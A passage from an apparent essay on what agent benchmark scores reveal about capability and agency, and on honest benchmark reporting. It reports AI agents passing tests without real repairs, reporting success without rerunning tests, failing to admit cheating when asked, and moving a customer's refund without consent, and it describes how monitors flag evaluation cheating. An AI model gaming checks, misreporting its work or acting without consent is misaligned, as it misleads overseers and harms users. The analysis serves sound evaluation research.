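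By the same rule, a failure is weaker evidence when test conditions are bad. If systems with *C* pass 80% of the time and systems without it pass 5% of the time, one failure lowers the probability of *C* from 50% to 17%. If a clumsy harness reduces the pass rate of systems with *C* to 30%, a failure lowers the probability only to 42%.

### What it takes to have a capability

So far, *C* has been something a system either has or lacks, with no account of what having it consists of. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, approach this question by asking whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so he has to be reliable, but he might fail in a badly lit room and still have the ability. These points suggest what Harding and Sharadin consider the usual view among machine learning researchers,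 that a model can do something if it does so reliably under some conditions.

They reject this view because Kevin could be reliable for the wrong reason. He may have seen all the test vases before and memorised which were forgeries. Or he may be sorting them by wear, and the forgeries happen to be shabbier. They therefore propose that a model has a capability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. When its output is best explained this way, they say the model is "trying", without assuming that it has intentions.

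Harding and Sharadin also suggest a way to test for it. The output should change when a relevant detail of the input changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer if 24 replaces 23, but the same answer if the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to always say 57 will get the original question right but fail the first check. Evaluators discard outputs that fail either check, then calculate the model's success rate on the rest.

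For a coding agent, moving the bug to another function might be a relevant change, while renaming a file might be an irrelevant one. Agents rarely take exactly the same steps twice, so evaluators would have to compare the results of several attempts rather than the steps.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that no behavioural test can separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. They also discuss a model that developers have trained so thoroughly that it never attempts to write hate speech. Intuitively it has lost the ability, but perhaps it would still succeed if it tried. They mention a possible amendment from the philosophy of human abilities, under which a model's capabilities would also depend on what actions are practically available to it.

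A *deflationary* view holds that competence is just dependable success over a wide enough range of cases, with no hidden capacity behind it. Engineers often work with definitions of this sort, whatever their philosophical views. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured conditions. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present if average performance is well above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum chance of success on a problem to exclude lucky guesses. This minimum doesn't exclude memorized solutions, since an agent that replays a stored solution succeeds every time. To rule out such an agent, a deflationist has to require success across a wide range of cases.

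The deflationary view has the advantage that every claim about competence can be checked, and Harding and Sharadin concede part of it. They say it would be fair to credit Kevin with the ability to detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase. The main objection is that a pattern of successes doesn't explain why an agent succeeds. Saying that an agent usually repairs faults, for example, doesn't explain why it repaired 400 of them. Deflationists can reply that finding the explanation is the job of engineers, and that it need not be part of what "competence" means.

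That reply works for claims within the tested range. But people also use scores to predict what an agent will do with next year's code, which no evaluator can sample today. To extend the pattern to new cases, they need a reason to think the same method will keep working, and it helps to know what the method is. The accounts disagree most sharply about a replaying agent with a complete store, which a deflationist would call competent and Millière and Rathkopf would not. Since nobody could build such a store for open-ended work, the disagreement matters little for real agents.

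### Evidence about how an agent succeeds

The easiest evidence to gather comes from changing surface details. Harding and Sharadin describe a study of BERT, an early language model that did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from others. Three simple rules could largely explain its score. One was to answer "yes" if the sentences shared enough words. When researchers wrote examples for which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did worse.

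A drop in score can be ambiguous, however, because the change may have made the task harder in a way unrelated to the ability being tested. Language models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Critics reordered the alphabet, found that the models did worse and concluded that they lacked a general capacity for analogy. Defenders replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which models do badly without a tool such as Python. If that is right, scores should recover when models have the tool.

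*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on models that process images as well as text, turns this idea into a general method. It measures a model's success on a step with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with wrong answers to them. If a model gets 40% with no help and 85% with correct earlier answers, it can do the step itself, and most of its failures begin in earlier steps.

Running each task several times can show whether a model no longer solves it or solves it only on some attempts. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) calls the first a loss of capability and the second a loss of reliability. Suppose a model solves nine of ten tasks on all four attempts in familiar surroundings. If it then solves six every time and four never in altered surroundings, it has lost capability in the paper's terms. If it still solves nine, but none of them on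 all four attempts, it has lost reliability. All 13 models in the study lost some tasks completely in one set of altered surroundings. Four failures in a row don't prove that the capacity has gone, though, since the new surroundings may have introduced an obstacle.

New tasks are a harder test for an agent that relies on stored answers, because patches memorised for one project will not work in another. Failure on a new task is weaker evidence about competence than success, because the new project may use a library the agent does not know.

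Errors can show differences between agents with equal scores. If two agents each fail 20 of 100 tasks for unrelated reasons, they should have about four failures in common. If they have 18 in common, they probably share a weakness, unless those tasks are faulty. The content of the errors can also suggest how an agent works. An agent that repeatedly edits the file whose name best matches the issue, even when the fault is elsewhere, is probably relying on names.

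The most direct evidence comes from inside the model, as with the networks that had learned modular addition before their scores showed it. But Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers can find a pattern in a network that does little or nothing to produce its output. To check, researchers need to alter the suspected mechanism and see whether the behaviour changes, which outsiders usually can't do with commercial models.

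### Five criteria for "cognitive depth"

An agent may have all the abilities a task requires and still use them badly over a long run. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) found that models' underlying abilities only partly explained how well they carried out operations in a set of banking tasks. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (October 2026), Upreti, Sypherd and Belle propose five criteria, each scored from 0 to 1, for evaluating how an agent conducts itself over the whole trajectory.

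| Criterion | What the agent should do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones | Edit both kinds of detail |
| Temporal continuity | Keep track of facts and of its own earlier actions | Insert contradictions and lengthen the session |
| Multimodal coordination | Combine information from several tools or media | Remove tools and compare the results |
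| Adaptive interaction | Change strategy after feedback | Put errors into the tools' outputs |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Notice when it is going wrong and act on it | Vary the difficulty and include unsolvable tasks |

Upreti and colleagues illustrate the criteria with an agent that has to fix a failing test. The agent suspects that a check on whether a login token has expired should use `<=` instead of `<`, and corrects it. The test then fails in a different way. The agent edits the file again, accidentally restores the original `<` and reports success without rerunning the test. An ordinary benchmark would record only the failure. An evaluator using the criteria can trace it to the agent's memory of its own edit, its handling of the new error and its decision to stop without checking.

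In the reverse situation, which they call *capability overstatement*, an agent passes the benchmark's threshold but falls below the threshold for one of the criteria. They regard this as evidence that the score reflects an artefact more than the underlying capability. The idea is useful because it gives evaluators something specific to compare a score with. But a low score on a criterion can have other causes. The task may not need the behaviour it measures, as Upreti and colleagues accept for a program that only writes summaries. An agent that can repair a fault with a text editor alone would score low on coordination because it doesn't need its other tools, but that doesn't make the repair an artefact. The altered test may also have added an unrelated demand, as the reordered alphabet perhaps did.

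The proposal has no results yet. Upreti and colleagues describe their example as illustrative and leave open what the thresholds should be and whether the five criteria are enough. Their central hypothesis is that agents with the same benchmark score will have different profiles, and that these differences will predict failures in use. Testing it would require running matched agents repeatedly on unseen tasks. The profile measures only behaviour, so it can show where an agent fails but may not show why.

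### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agents A and B each pass 80 of 100 software tasks. Evaluators then rename the files in every project, update all references to them and confirm that the maintainers' fixes still pass the tests. They also reorder the tasks, in case an agent keeps notes between tasks and relies on each task's position.

| | Original | New file names | New task order | Both changes |
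|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 79 | 80 | 78 |
| Agent B | 80 | 37 | 78 | 35 |

The original scores gave as much reason to call one agent competent as the other. The new scores show that B depends heavily on file names and hardly at all on task order.

For a deflationist, whether B is as competent as A depends on the range of tasks considered. They are equally competent at the original 100 tasks, but only A is competent at repairing software in general, because other projects won't use the benchmark's file names. On this view, there is no further fact about B's competence.

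Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the evaluators would discard the 45 passes that B lost when both changes were made, because a new file name is irrelevant to the fault. If 10 of B's 20 original failures also fail the checks, 35 of the remaining 45 attempts are passes, a success rate of 78%. B could then appear about as able as A. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts, and here the 55 discarded attempts are a more important finding than the success rate. They would still say that B has a limited ability in a workplace where it meets only familiar tasks, just as an auctioneer could employ Kevin to check vases he had already seen.

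B would score low on context sensitivity under the five criteria, and its original 80 would probably count as capability overstatement. But that label covers both an agent that replays stored fixes and one that repairs code well but has a search tool that works only with familiar file names. Millière and Rathkopf's warning about auxiliary factors applies to the second case, because B's skill at repair would be intact.

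The evaluators can find out by opening the right file for B, so it doesn't have to search, and replacing the original fault with a new one. If B repairs the new fault, the search tool was the obstacle. If B inserts the maintainers' old fix and leaves the new fault in place, it was reproducing that fix from memory.

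## Whether task success is evidence of agency

If the second agent does repair the new fault, it has the capacity to repair software, but that doesn't show that it acts for a goal. Competence and agency don't always occur together. Dung points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a pocket calculator does sums reliably but seeks nothing, while bacteria can do very little but reliably move away from harmful substances.

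### Three senses of "agent"

In the software industry, "agent" means a product, a language model that uses tools in a loop, though companies define it differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own process and tool use. A system whose programmers fixed every step in advance could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) uses a broader notion still, the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents.

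In a second, behavioural sense, an agent is something that keeps pursuing a goal as conditions change. If one route is blocked, it looks for another.

Philosophers often use "agent" in a more demanding sense, to mean a being that acts for reasons. A clerk who refuses a refund because the policy forbids it treats the policy as a reason. A jammed till also leaves the customer without a refund, but it doesn't act for a reason.

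Every system on an agent leaderboard is already an agent in the product sense, so its score is no further evidence of that. But people describe the results in words that suit the other two senses. They say that the agent tried one fix, decided against it and found a better one, which leads readers to think that it wanted to repair the fault. Such impressions affect how people use the products. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which users were so unsure how far an agent would go that they hesitated to give it instructions.

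### Four accounts and their tests

The least demanding account is the *intentional stance* of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In Dung's summary, a system has a goal if attributing that goal helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. An opponent can anticipate a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to capture the queen, but saying that a calculator wants to get its sums right adds nothing to a description of what the buttons do. Dennett and Dung both think that this usefulness depends on a real pattern in the behaviour, which exists whether or not anybody notices it.

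*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition is meant to exclude systems that produce a good result by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

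Their example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%

If the ice made the mouse slip 75% of the time, these figures would swap. A mouse that knew this and still wanted the cheese would start choosing left. Kenton and colleagues count the mouse as an agent if it makes this switch. The test requires changing what the actions do, and an ordinary benchmark doesn't change that.

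Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks to a system's history instead. For him, an agent must have learned to produce its outputs through a process that is sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. One of his examples is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward). After each action, the system corrects its estimate of that action's value by an amount that depends on

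error = *R* + γ*Q*(next) − *Q*(now)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(now) is the current estimate for the action, *Q*(next) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose opening a drawer earns nothing but reveals a key, and the system already values picking up the key at 10. With γ at 0.9 and an initial estimate of 0 for opening the drawer, the error is 0 + 9 − 0, or 9. The system therefore raises its estimate for opening the drawer, although the drawer itself earned no reward.

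An image classifier's trainers supply the right label for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin argued in 2022 that, for the same reason, language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents. A model also trained by reinforcement learning over long runs with tools, in which early actions received credit for later results, could meet his condition for agency.

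Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether a system that stops learning after training is an agent. Kenton and colleagues generally say it isn't, because its policy can no longer adapt, though they count the training process as an agent. Butlin thinks the system is still an agent, because its actions result from the right kind of learning. But he thinks a copy trained to imitate the system by being shown the correct move in each situation isn't an agent, even though it does exactly what the original does.

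If Butlin is right, no benchmark could settle whether a system is an agent, because the original and the copy would get the same score on all of them. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to predict behaviour, since two systems that always act alike need no separate predictions. His account is more plausible as an explanation of what makes a goal the system's own and not just an observer's description.

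Dung doubts that any single property is enough, so he describes agency along five dimensions, each with degrees:

- *Goal-directedness* is seeking or maintaining certain states. At a higher level, the system chooses actions by the value of their outcomes. To test for this in animals, researchers make a reward worthless and see whether the animal still works for it.
- *Autonomy* is starting to act without a prompt and, at a higher level, relying on what one has learned more than on what a designer built in.
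- *Efficacy* is affecting the world without somebody else's help.
- *Planning* is making decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, for which Dung thinks it is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

A system without at least minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. Among agents, one has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension of agency and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore can't be ranked by overall agency, which a leaderboard with a single column of scores can't represent.

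The highest dimension of agency, acting for reasons, is also the most disputed. Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that learning systems can reasonably be said to act for reasons if they search ahead using a model of their environment. Dung replies that this kind of search is only the higher form of goal-directedness, because similar calculations could happen in a part of the brain that a person can neither reflect on nor experience.

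### What current benchmarks measure

Lassiter and Bent's survey also has five dimensions, though not the same five. The last column of the table applies their definitions to SWE-bench and tau-bench.

| Dimension | Definition | What a score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Understanding and affecting the surroundings | A good deal, since the code or database must end up right |
| Learning and adaptation | Improving and changing behaviour | Little, since nobody compares early attempts with later ones |
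| Autonomy | Operating without outside guidance | Little, since the set-up fixes how much guidance every system gets |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Forming, understanding and achieving objectives | Whether the system achieved an objective it was given, but not whether it can form one |
| Temporal coherence | Consistent memory, context and intent | Only lapses serious enough to make an attempt fail |

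Lassiter and Bent are harsher. They conclude that the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which include these two, measure only specific capabilities, such as competitive programming, and not the components of the five dimensions. That is fair for learning and autonomy, but it seems too strong for environmental interaction, since the survey itself lists tool use as a component there. The survey has no counterpart to Dung's intentionality, so even a system with top marks on all five dimensions might not act for reasons.

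### The argument from long tasks

The best case for reading agency into a score relies on the length of the tasks. It is hard to believe that a system could work for the equivalent of a person's whole day, through dozens of errors and dead ends, without pursuing anything. The argument has three premises:

1. Completing a long task requires the sustained pursuit of a goal.
2. The system completed a long task.
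3. Anything that sustains the pursuit of a goal is an agent.

Four simple cases put pressure on these premises.

A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees all winter despite open windows and cold nights. If correcting for disturbances is enough for pursuing a goal, the third premise makes the thermostat an agent, which few people would accept. On Kenton and colleagues' account, the thermostat alone is not an agent because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. (Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring.) The third premise is defensible only if "pursuit" includes changing one's method when it stops working.

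A fixed script is a problem for the first premise. Butlin mentions a robot programmed to move efficiently through one maze. Each turn serves a purpose, but the programmer worked out the route. A script of 10,000 commands could likewise complete a week's work if nothing unexpected happened, so a task's length alone doesn't rule out a script. Like the lookup machines discussed earlier, a script becomes impractical when the environment can respond in many ways. A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so it doesn't directly measure how often the agent had to change its approach.

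The do-nothing agent is a problem for the second premise. It passes tau-bench tasks in which the database should stay as it is, and it would still pass if the task lasted a month. It resembles the rock in the pipe because it gets the right result without adjusting to what the customer wants. The premise therefore has to require more than a passing grade.

*A language model whose harness supplies the plan and the retries* is the hardest case, and the closest to real products. Suppose the harness divides a job into 20 steps, gives the model one step at a time, checks each result reliably and allows up to five attempts. If the model succeeds at each step 70% of the time, independently, its chance of completing the job is

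without retries: 0.7²⁰ = 0.08%

with retries: (1 − 0.3⁵)²⁰ = 95%

The model's skill is the same in both cases. Nearly all the persistence comes from a few lines of ordinary code that rerun failed steps.

The combination of model and harness might still be an agent, even if the model alone isn't. We could test this by making one step of its plan impossible, say by withdrawing a library it needs, while leaving another way to finish the job. If the system rewrites the plan, it passes the kind of test that Kenton and colleagues propose, whereas a system that repeats the failed step until its attempts run out is following a script with gaps for the model to fill. They might not accept a pass as evidence of agency, because the model's weights are fixed, like those of the trained systems they exclude. But they count people as agents partly because people adapt when told that their actions now have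 different consequences, and a language model can also read such a message and change what it does.

| Case | Does attributing a goal help predict it? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Did it learn from the later results of its actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly more than its rule does | No | No |
| Fixed script | No, the script is a better guide | No | No |
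| Do-nothing agent | No | No | No |
| Model in a planning harness | Often | Depends on whether it can revise the plan | Depends on how developers trained the model |

Only the last case could be an agent by these tests, and whether it is one depends on facts about the harness and the training that the score doesn't include. Success on a long task is evidence of agency to the extent that the system had to change course and did so without the harness making the change for it.

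Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, think that people too readily assume that language-model agents can sustain coherent goals. These systems inherit the unpredictability of the models inside them, and the models keep no memory from one call to the next. Their *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) therefore proposes measuring stability separately from success. *Continuity*, for instance, is the share of later questions that an agent answers correctly using information from earlier in the session, such as an ID number it received three turns before. *Recovery* is how far an agent returns to its original state after something has misled it:

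recovery = 1 − (distance after correction / distance before correction)

If a correction halves the distance from the original state, recovery is 0.5. In the tests, agents' self-descriptions drifted further from the starting description as conversations went on.

These measures could reveal a lapse that an ordinary score doesn't show, but stability isn't agency either. *Persistence*, another measure, compares what an agent reports about its identity and aims in successive sessions, so a script that printed the same sentence every time would get a perfect score.

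### Can a prompt give a system a goal of its own?

Even if a system pursues a goal in the behavioural sense, one might object that the goal belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. A hammer helps to build a house without having the goal of building it. Dung notes that ChatGPT starts acting only when somebody prompts it, whereas an animal can act without being prompted.

An agent can adopt a goal that someone else gave it, as an employee does when she makes the success of her manager's project her own goal. Dung argues that a theory of agency should allow for goals with different origins, since otherwise it would rule out artificial agents by definition. It is more useful to ask who makes the adjustments when something goes wrong. If the system notices an obstacle and finds another way, it has adopted the goal, at least in the behavioural sense, whereas if the user has to notice each obstacle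 and write a new instruction, the user is the one pursuing the goal.

The employee can also object to the project, weigh it against her other commitments, or give it up when she sees that it is pointless. A coding benchmark does not reward these abilities, because a system that questioned whether an issue was worth fixing would fail the task.

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, describes agents that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals as readable text. Researchers could further test such a system for agency by replacing its stored goal halfway through a run. If the system switched to the new goal with no sign of conflict with its earlier work, that would suggest that it follows whatever goal is stored. An employee whose brief was changed halfway through a project would probably ask who had changed it. If the system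 noticed the change, that wouldn't prove that it had endorsed the original goal, but it would show that it does more than obey the latest text.

Task success also does not show which goal an agent adopted. An agent whose patch passes SWE-bench's tests may have been trying to repair the fault or only to pass the tests. These aims lead to different behaviour only when the tests can be passed without a repair. Agents that took shortcuts in such cases gave some evidence of aiming at the score, though an unclear instruction can produce the same behaviour.

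### Measuring goal-directedness apart from success

A system may fail because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

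goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

where "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the result of choosing actions at random, and "achievable" is what the model would get if it fully used its measured abilities.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure the blocks, but the measurements are noisy, so a careful builder measures each block several times and averages the results. In a separate test, the researchers ask the model only to estimate a block's height. They use its errors on that test to simulate which blocks it would choose in the tower task if it measured as carefully there.

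Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. A model that was worse at measuring and could achieve only 17 cm would score 1 for towers of the same height. It would score higher because it made full use of its ability, even though it was no better at the task.

In spring 2025, the team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. The length of the text they had to handle didn't explain the drop.

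Goal-directedness also differed from success. On a task that required planning and then building two equal towers, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it only had to build, but did no better than the others on the whole task, so its goal-directedness score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it remained well short of what its abilities allowed.

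Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness depends on the model using its full ability in the small tests. If it underperforms there too, the researchers will underestimate what it could achieve and overestimate its goal-directedness. The experiments used toy blocks and no harness, and they left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The results therefore don't show how current agents would perform. The researchers also measured pursuit of only the stated goal. A model whose training favoured short answers might have been effectively pursuing brevity instead.

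A high value doesn't establish agency either. A thermostat that does everything its one switch allows would score close to 1. A stored script that built the best tower but failed the separate measuring test could even score above 1. Everitt and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a sign that they have misjudged the system's abilities, which would be a useful warning here.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of a model's behaviour with an examination of its internals. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through grids with walls to a goal square. The model made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, but its performance did not change significantly when the researchers reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. A memorised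 route would have failed after most of these changes, so success on the altered grids is better evidence that the model was pursuing the goal than success on the original ones.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with a key and no door, so someone looking only at the success rate would have had almost no hint that something besides the stated goal was influencing its moves.

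A system's behaviour doesn't always show whether it has lost track of its goal or misjudged where it is. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained *probes*, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A wrong move that fits a mistaken map looks more like an error about the world than a lack of purpose. But the map, like other patterns researchers find inside networks, may have little effect on the moves. The study also tested only one model, in an environment it could see completely.

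### Prediction, responsibility and moral status

If a system is called an agent in the product sense, we can predict little beyond its ability to act through its tools. A score adds an estimate of how well it will do on similar tasks. The behavioural sense supports a stronger prediction, that the system will look for another route if people block its usual one. This helps a customer whose booking system is down, but is worrying when the block is a safety measure. Everitt and colleagues consider excessive goal-directedness a precondition for an AI system to use unsafe means to pursue a distant goal. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring and controlling agency directly, as a property independent of intelligence. Benchmark scores would be a poor basis for such controls, because they also rise when a system becomes more skilled but not more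 persistent.

Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* defines an agent as morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. The airline agent that moved James Taylor's $414 to his gift card without asking got full marks. To blame the agent itself, rather than the people who built or installed it, we would need reason to think that it could recognise the need for his consent as a reason to wait, and act on that reason. It would have got the same marks with or without that ability. Dung treats acting on moral reasons as a special kind of agency that agents in general needn't have, so even ranking high on all five of his dimensions wouldn't make a system blameworthy.

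Evidence about a system's reasons for acting has to come from something other than task success. To assess whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines the models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. Benchmarks provide evidence about these dispositions, but only in the situations that the tasks include.

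A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to Dung, the dominant view is that this depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Software tasks don't test for sentience. Some philosophers think agency could be enough without it. Dung doesn't take a position, but he describes what each dimension of agency might contribute. Minimal goal-directedness is necessary for any moral status based on agency, but it doesn't show that a being's interests matter to it. Planning would give a being long-term interests, which might count against ending its existence, but only if its interests matter morally. The most promising candidate is the ability to reflect on and endorse one's interests, because a being that does this has begun to care about them, but a system can repair every fault in SWE-bench without doing this.

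A low score is also poor evidence against moral status. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have goals, plans and reasons like anyone else. Yet they lack efficacy in Dung's sense and would fail most tests of tool use.

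## The ethics of publishing, using and running agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks affect many people, though they can't show whether an agent itself matters morally. A developer that publishes a misleading score may wrong the buyers who trust it and the rivals who reported their own scores fairly. When a company or public office acts on a score, the decision affects its staff, customers or citizens. Running a test can also harm people who have never heard of it, if an agent gains access to their computers.

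### What developers owe their readers

A developer knows how many times it ran a test, which settings it tried and how much help it gave the agent. Readers usually see one number and have to trust the developer for the rest, so the developer can mislead them without publishing anything false.

The easiest way to inflate a benchmark score is to pick the best settings after seeing the results. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a harness, each giving the agent a 60% chance of success on any task. On 100 tasks, luck typically moves a score by about five points, so the best of the ten runs will score about 67.5% on average. The developer can truthfully publish that figure, but a buyer who runs the same version again should expect 60%. To avoid this, the developer could choose the version on one set of tasks and report its score on another. Otherwise, it should tell readers how many versions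 it tried and the range of their scores.

Human help can make a score misleading in the same way. Suppose an agent finishes 50 of 100 jobs alone and 20 more after an engineer tells it which file to look at. The developer could report 70 completed jobs, but 20 of those needed the engineer, and a buyer who planned to run the agent overnight would get 50. People also do a lot of work before a test, such as building the harness, but the buyer may get the harness with the product, while the engineer stays with the developer. Readers therefore need to know how often people stepped in during the run, what they did and how long it took.

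Claims of "human-level" work depend on a comparison that can easily go wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, give the example of diagnosis from X-rays. Researchers often score doctors on yes-or-no answers, while a model reports a degree of confidence, so its result depends on the chosen cut-off. In METR's maintainer study, an agent would have needed only about 68% of its patches accepted to match people. A developer who claims human-level work should say which people the agent was compared with, what time and tools they had, and whether a tie counts as a success.

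Even a fair comparison fails if the grader is wrong. In a talk also called *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Daniel Kang, one of the researchers behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, names Sakana AI among the start-ups that have claimed superhuman performance. He says that 31% of the Sakana programs that KernelBench had graded as correct were incorrect. A developer with a surprising result has particular reason to check the grader before announcing it.

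### The audit-trail proposal

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule that every leaderboard must have an audit trail. The trail would accompany the score and state how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the organisers did to limit leaks, and how uncertain the score is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, readers would also get a separate score for that part.

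OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro shows why the second score matters. The best model had passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, and one of the two reviews judged 200 tasks broken. Depending on how many of those 200 the model passed, it solved anywhere from about 387 (73%) to all 531 of the sound tasks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't work out where in that range the model falls.

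Developers already mention some problems in footnotes. OpenAI put an asterisk on the SWE-bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic included a similar footnote in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. These warnings are better than none, but a buyer can't tell from them whether to subtract one point or thirty.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its own Expert-SWE test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't say what the tasks were or who had checked them, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 4.6-point gain reflects better programming.

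The proposal would be expensive to follow in full. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, for a total of at least 828 reviews covering just over a quarter of the benchmark. Few university groups could pay for that, so a strict rule might leave leaderboards to rich companies. But any developer can report its settings, dates and number of runs almost for free, though the papers that introduced the main agent benchmarks disclosed little of this. The tasks need reviewing only once for each version of a benchmark, and its maintainers could publish the review for every developer to cite.

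### Official guidance on cheating

An audit trail also has to cover the attempts themselves, and reading trajectories takes a long time. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how its AI centre, CAISI, uses language models to help review them. CAISI first had the models flag too much on purpose, including, for example, every internet search. People then read the flagged attempts and refined the rules. The models became more reliable when CAISI gave them each task's intended solution and concrete examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models, because a single model sometimes makes mistakes. Asking the agent whether it cheated can't replace this review, because AISI found that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked, according to CyberScoop.

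NIST encourages evaluators to share their transcripts. The SWE-bench team publishes records of the attempts on its leaderboard, and outsiders used them to assess how much agents had benefited from reading projects' histories. CAISI, which had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't make clear which was right.

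The guidance also covers the instructions that agents receive. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench told models not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability. But its staff thought it reasonable for a model to download the target's source code, as a human researcher often would. A model that took the rule literally would have worked without it. The new rule allows the download but forbids looking up detailed analyses and ready-made attacks. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* points out that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of their instructions. A vague rule can therefore be unfair to a developer whose model behaved well.

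Closing a loophole can make a test less realistic. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, which prevents agents from looking up fixes but also denies them documentation that any programmer would use. In cybersecurity evaluations, it lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites. NIST leaves the policy to each benchmark's designers but wants them to state what access agents should have, so that evaluators can at least use the same conditions.

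This guidance is voluntary, so developers can ignore all of it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a broader document, also voluntary, that CAISI opened for comment until 31 March 2026. In one response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers drew on their work on agent reliability.

### When secrecy is justified

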